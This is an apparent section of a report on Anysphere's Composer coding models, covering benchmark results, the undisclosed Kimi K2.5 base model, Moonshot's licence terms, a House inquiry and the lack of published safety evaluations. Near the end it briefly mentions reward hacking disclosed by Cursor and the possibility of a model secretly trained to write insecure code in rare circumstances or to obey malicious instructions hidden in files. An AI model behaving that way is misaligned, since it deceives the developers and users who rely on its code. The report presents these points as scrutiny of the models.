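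Composer 2.5 scored much lower on the newer version of Anysphere's own test, CursorBench. In July 2026, Cursor reported a score of 63.2% for it on CursorBench 3.1, at $0.55 a task. GPT-5.5's best result was 64.3% at $4.37, and Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 72.9% at $18.02. By November, Anysphere had moved to CursorBench 4.0, which added longer tasks. Cursor reported 27.7% for Composer 2.5 on that version, where Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score of 57.8%.

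The harder tasks in the new edition of CursorBench lowered Composer 2.5's score more than most other models'. In July it led Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort by 8 points, but on the new edition the two were level. The older edition may have suited Composer, or Composer may cope less well with long tasks. The results also count against the suspicion that Anysphere picks tasks to flatter its own models, since the company published a table with its Composer model 73rd out of 81 entries and Anthropic's models in the top five places. Epoch AI, a research group, also lists CursorBench results, but it copies them from Cursor, so its listing isn't a second measurement.

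By then Composer 2.5 had also lost its advantage on price. Eleven entries in the November table scored higher for less money. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model, at its lowest effort setting, reached 30.9% for $0.08 a task, while Composer 2.5 cost $0.68. Cursor still called Composer 2.5 "our most price efficient coding model" after the change of name to Grok Build, and sold it at the same price per token as in May.

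## Which model lay underneath

On launch day, a user in Cursor's Hacker News thread asked whether Composer was a fine-tune of an existing open-source model. Sasha Rush replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training," and said the team thought this was the best way to get a strong interactive agent. Another user took this to mean that it was, and that Rush wouldn't name the model. Rush did not answer that comment or a question about whether Anysphere had trained the model from scratch.

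Rush was much more direct about Grok. When a user brought up rumours that Cheetah, the earlier prototype, was a Grok model, Rush called them "straight up untrue" and said Anysphere had developed both Cheetah and Composer in-house. That doesn't settle who pretrained either model, because a company can train someone else's base model for months and fairly call the result in-house work.

Willison noticed the omission the same day. He asked whether Anysphere had trained Composer from scratch or started from an open-weight model such as Qwen, from Alibaba, or GLM, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. He described Rush's answers as evasive.

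### What users noticed

Users soon found signs that Composer was built on a Chinese model. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* (2025) quoted an investor who said that Composer had switched its "inner monologue" to Chinese while he was building something, and that he couldn't get it back to English. Others saw Chinese text in the code it wrote.

A model can only reason in Chinese if it has trained on a lot of Chinese text, and RL that scores results won't discourage this unless the developer penalizes it. Composer's switch to Chinese is therefore consistent with a base model from a Chinese lab. But most large models have trained on plenty of Chinese web pages, and a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs could also start switching without sharing any of its parameters. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases*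 went too far in treating a Chinese base for Composer as an established fact. It had better evidence about Windsurf, a rival editor that had launched its own new model, because Z.ai publicly congratulated Windsurf on the launch.

A developer quoted by Recode China AI offered a more specific clue, that Composer used the same tokenizer as DeepSeek's models. If a product reports token counts, an outsider can check this by sending it odd strings, such as rare words and long runs of spaces, and comparing the counts with those from DeepSeek's published tokenizer. After enough exact matches there is little room for doubt. (Recode China AI didn't explain how the developer had checked.)

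If Composer's tokenizer matched DeepSeek's, that would be decent evidence that Composer was built from DeepSeek's weights. A model's parameters include a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so a company that starts from DeepSeek's weights will normally keep DeepSeek's tokenizer. But a match wouldn't be proof, because anyone can download the tokenizer and train a different model with it.

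People proposed different base models. In the launch thread, a researcher from outside Cursor said it was GLM-4.5 or GLM-4.6, citing the Chinese reasoning and arguing that no other model would make sense. Another commenter suspected "a sort of sonnet model" because Composer wrote too much documentation, as Sonnet 4.5 does. Months later, someone else said it was Qwen but gave no evidence.

A DeepSeek tokenizer would count against both GLM and Qwen, which have their own. Sonnet can't have been the base, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, though Anysphere could have trained on Sonnet's outputs. The argument for GLM by elimination is also weak, because Anysphere had several good candidates. Recode China AI noted that four of the top five open models in November 2025 came from four different Chinese labs. The clues make a Chinese open-weight base fairly likely, but they don't identify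 which one.

### What Anysphere said later

Anysphere's later statements are better evidence. In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Cassano said that the team had worked only on RL for Composer 1. When Huang asked why Anysphere didn't pretrain its own model, Cassano answered that starting with pretraining and working up to RL would have taken a very long time, so the team started with RL to get something useful to customers quickly. He hoped the next versions would be "our own model instead of basing it off an open source base".

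Cursor's *Composer 2*, the launch post of March 2026, credited that model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run". That phrase alone would still fit if Anysphere had pretrained Composer 1, a large MoE model, from scratch. Cassano's account rules this out, because the team had put off pretraining to save time.

So someone other than Anysphere pretrained Composer 1's base model. The base was very probably an open-weight model, although Cassano's remark about open-source bases applied most directly to Composer 2.

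Anysphere doesn't appear to have named Composer 1's base model since. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Composer 1's scores but not its base, and the Composer 2.5 announcement doesn't mention the base either. The two appearances of "Qwen" in the podcast transcript are probably transcription errors, because both passages are about the model under Composer 2, which Cassano had already identified as Kimi. Kimi K2.5 came out too late to be Composer 1's base.

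By a rough estimate, the unnamed lab did more than nine tenths of the computation behind Composer 1. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), an analysis of Cursor's posts, reports that Composer 1.5 kept Composer 1's base and had 20 times as much RL compute, and that its post-training took more compute than pretraining the base had. The estimate depends on how much more. If it took only slightly more, Composer 1's RL used about a twentieth of the base's pretraining compute, or 5% of the combined total. If it took twice as much, the share rises to 9%.

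### How Kimi K2.5 came out

Anysphere launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming its base model. VentureBeat reported that a developer called Fynn identified it within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local debugging program that showed each outgoing request. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

The label names Kimi K2.5 and RL, and also seems to give a date, 17 March, and a training step. Fynn's post, which drew 2.6 million views, concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", but this left out the continued pretraining. Cursor quickly blocked this kind of interception. According to Fynn, it had already done so for Composer 1.5, which may help explain why nobody has produced a similar label for the earlier models.

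Some Moonshot employees were unhappy at first. Yulun Du, who led pretraining at Moonshot, pointed out that the tokenizers were similar and questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence. Two colleagues said Cursor was not authorized to use the model this way. All three later deleted their posts.

On 20 March, Moonshot took the opposite position in a message of congratulations from its official account, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The company said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI's hosting platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

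The employees may not have known about a deal made through Fireworks, or the companies may have settled the matter after the complaints. Neither company has published a contract that would show which happened.

Anysphere confirmed the base too. "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" Robinson wrote, according to Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model*. He said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base, and the rest from Anysphere's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported this as a quarter of the pretraining, but eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat give it as a share of all the compute. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start, and promised to fix that for the next model.

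### What the licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition that any commercial product using the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

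*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* put Cursor's annual revenue at around $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the threshold. Cursor's interface didn't show Kimi's name. Monachus Solutions' *Cursor Composer 2 Model Provenance Misrepresentation* (2026), a security advisory issued on 20 March, called the omission a licence violation and rated it "High" severity.

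The clause is vague in places. Moonshot introduced it with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and people on an open-source licensing mailing list soon began arguing about it. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether it would cover someone who only used Kimi to clean data for training another model, and what counts as a "derivative work" of a model. These are fair questions, but they don't help Anysphere much, because it trained Kimi's own parameters further and sold the result, which is a clear case of a derivative work.

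If the public licence was Anysphere's only permission, Cursor should have displayed the name. But a copyright holder can also grant permission on other terms, and Moonshot said it had authorized the arrangement. It is therefore hard to say with confidence that Anysphere violated the licence, though it is unclear from Moonshot's statement whether the permission covered the missing credit or when Moonshot gave it.

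Moonshot's next major licence was stricter on companies that host models, as Fireworks did here. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 licence requires a business selling access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue, including that of affiliates, passes $20 million over 12 months.

### What Anysphere disclosed afterwards

The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, published later in March, named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained how the team had chosen it. Anysphere compared three Chinese open-weight models on three tests. FreshBench consists of factual questions about code libraries, drawn from cases where an earlier Composer had to look something up. In the state-tracking test, a model recreates a file after a long series of edits, and the score is the number of wrong characters. The last test adds up the model's next-token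 penalties, described earlier, over Anysphere's private code.

| Candidate | FreshBench (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Total penalty on private code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi K2.5 came first on one of the three tests, and DeepSeek V3.2 won the other two. The team said it chose Kimi for its generally strong performance and other reasons, including how efficiently it ran on Anysphere's systems. The team ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents because RL can change those drastically.

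VentureBeat argued that Western labs offered few open-weight alternatives to Kimi K2.5. Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's largest open-weight model used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi K2.5's 32 billion.

Anysphere also kept Sanger's promise by saying in its May announcement that Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes an accompanying chart in which Anysphere accounts for 85% of the compute, and Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 for 7.5% each. By that split, Anysphere used 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base, up from 3 times for Composer 2.

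### Whether the omission matters

Most commentators accepted that Anysphere was entitled to build on an open-weight model. The Decoder called it common practice and often the smarter path. Tunguz, an investor, described the choice as practical, since the best open model was Chinese. The Decoder objected to Anysphere selling the result under Cursor's own brand without saying where it came from. It thought Anysphere would have done better to boast about matching expensive models by building on an open one.

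A stronger defence is that so much extra training produces a different model, so a customer learns little from the name of the base. Benchmark results partly support this for Composer 2. It far outscored unmodified Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench-3, but on SWE-bench Multilingual it barely beat the score Moonshot had reported for K2.5, so how much the models differ depends on the task.

The defence is much weaker for Composer 1 if Anysphere's share of the compute was close to 5%. A small amount of RL can still change how a model behaves, but most of Composer 1's programming knowledge must have come from its base model.

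The omission also makes it hard to judge Anysphere's research. The launch post credited Composer 2's gains to continued pretraining and didn't mention that Anysphere had also switched to a newer base model. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* points out that the CursorBench score rose nearly three times as much from Composer 1.5 to 2 as from 1 to 1.5, and suggests that RL alone was yielding diminishing returns. That may be right, but some of the larger gain could have come from Moonshot's work on the new base model.

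Nobody outside Anysphere can compare Composer 1 with its base model, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from its benchmark scores about how well the RL worked. They can at least make that comparison for Composer 2, whose base model is Kimi K2.5.

VentureBeat argued that corporate buyers need to know what is inside a supplier's product for their compliance and security reviews. A company with a rule against Chinese models has never been able to tell whether Composer 1 breaks it.

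In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an inquiry and wrote to Anysphere about Composer 2. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked how the company chose its models and what contact it had with Chinese suppliers, and requested a briefing from the employees involved. Particle News' *House Republicans Probe Airbnb and Anysphere* adds that they asked about security checks on the weights before deployment.

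Jones reported that the lawmakers were worried about Americans sharing data with AI companies in China. This seems the weakest of their concerns in Composer's case, because running downloaded weights on Fireworks' machines doesn't by itself send anything to Moonshot.

Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and a buyer would struggle to detect this by testing. The committees' announcement gave no example of such behaviour in Composer. It put more weight on accusations that Moonshot had trained on American models' outputs without permission. Such training can copy a model's abilities but not its safeguards.

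The inquiry was still going at the end of July, when the committees also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer American companies competitive abilities, lower costs and more room to customize (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

### No published safety evaluation

Anysphere doesn't appear to have published a system card, or any other safety evaluation, for any version of Composer. Many AI developers release a system card with a new model to report how they tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.

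The closest thing to a safety evaluation is a set of tests in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* of how the model handles vague requests, follows instructions and responds to interruptions, and whether it refrains from editing code when the user has only asked a question. These behaviours matter to a programmer, but the tests don't show whether Composer would help someone write malware or obey malicious instructions hidden in a file it reads. The report also says that Anysphere restricted internet access from its training sandboxes to limit harm outside them, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't test the model.

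Cursor's Composer 2.5 announcement disclosed the reward hacking described earlier, but it included no safety tests either. Tests of Kimi K2.5 wouldn't be a substitute, because further training can weaken a model's refusals and most of Composer 2's training came after Moonshot's. For Composer 1, buyers can't look up even the base model's safety results.
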